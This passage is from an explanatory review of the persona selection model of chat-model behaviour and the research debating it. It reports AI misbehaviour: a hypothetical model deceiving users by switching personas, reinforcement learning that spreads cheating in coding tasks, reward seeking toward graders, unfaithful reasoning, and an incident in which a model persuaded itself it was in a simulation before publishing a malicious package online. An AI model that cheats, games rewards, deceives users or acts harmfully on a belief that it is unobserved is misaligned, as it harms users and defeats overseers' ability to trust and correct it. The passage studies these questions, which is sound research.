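If models are pulled back towards their pretrained behaviour, the second row seems more likely, because the rare trait is further from its pretrained level. If later training instead provides evidence against both traits, the first row is more likely.

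A researcher could test whether rare traits fade faster than common ones by training one model on a common trait and another on a rare trait until they reach the same score, fine-tuning both on the same unrelated text, and measuring how much of each trait remained. The training examples for the two traits would need to be equally varied. Otherwise, the rare trait might fade faster because its examples were less varied rather than because it was rare.

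### Is the Assistant the whole explanation?

The persona selection model explains a chat model's behaviour as that of a character built from pretraining text. Heavy reinforcement learning might weaken the link between the behaviour and the character, because it rewards any behaviour that works, even if no speaker in the text ever acted that way. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and describe a range of possibilities.

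The shoggoth view, named after a tentacled monster in a popular meme, is that the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. The operating-system view, at the opposite extreme, is that the network just runs a simulation and all goals belong to the simulated characters. The router view, which lies between these, is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which persona speaks.

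Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, a character who knows what happened but lies about it. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the model deceives the user even though neither character is lying, so checking whether the Assistant is honest might not reveal the problem.

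The evidence is mixed. Outside a chat format, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do, which is evidence against a hidden agent that always pursues its own goals. But Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that assigned a harmless task to heads and a harmful one to tails, and that stopped just before the result of the coin toss. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically produced the two outcomes about equally often. Post-training had therefore changed how the model continued the user's words as well as the Assistant's. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced the rest of the text, or the network itself may have acquired them.

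Chat models also make mistakes that no human character would, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that these are often failed attempts to imitate a capable character. Similarly, if a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have got the fact wrong. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic slips, but it could excuse almost any behaviour that doesn't fit the account. If an oddity comes from a lack of skill, we would expect it to disappear as models become more capable, which could be tested.

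Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could create goals that don't belong to any persona. However, reusing a persona is often the easiest way for a network to fit the training data. Their informal impression is that their account didn't become less useful in 2025, although developers scaled up post-training substantially that year.

*RL creates split personas* argues that heavy reinforcement learning makes the persona depend on the situation. If one coding environment rewards cheating, the model becomes more likely to cheat in general, and even more likely to cheat in similar environments. Training in other environments cancels the general change but leaves some of the extra tendency to cheat in similar ones. A trait could then seem to have lasted in ordinary chats but be missing in long coding tasks.

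The post cites a real incident as an example but offers no new experiments. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious package on the real internet would be wrong. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, when it was actually online.

Another post, *how does reinforcement learning affect models*, argues that the persona account fails altogether under strong reinforcement learning, because models' written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful. This would be strong evidence if the reasoning were the Assistant's own speech, but weaker if the model treated it as rough work. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear which is the case.

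Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models became more likely to follow the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning progressed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. The result may therefore depend on the model or on how it was trained.

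A small experiment shows how far reinforcement learning can move a persona when the reward has no fixed standard. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had the chat model Qwen3.5-2B score each of its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and training reinforced the answers with higher scores. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself. The experiment had 60 runs, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the score.

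All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended in somewhat different personas. One model claimed human-like feelings, another was a Party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated word salad. One praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". The original model always identified itself as Qwen, but after training some models called themselves something else, including "the Guardian Angel of China".

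Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and didn't test the effect of most design choices. Many of the trained models answered "yes" to any question, so their claims to be conscious or have feelings are hard to interpret. Developers normally reward answers based on some outside standard, so their training should be less erratic.
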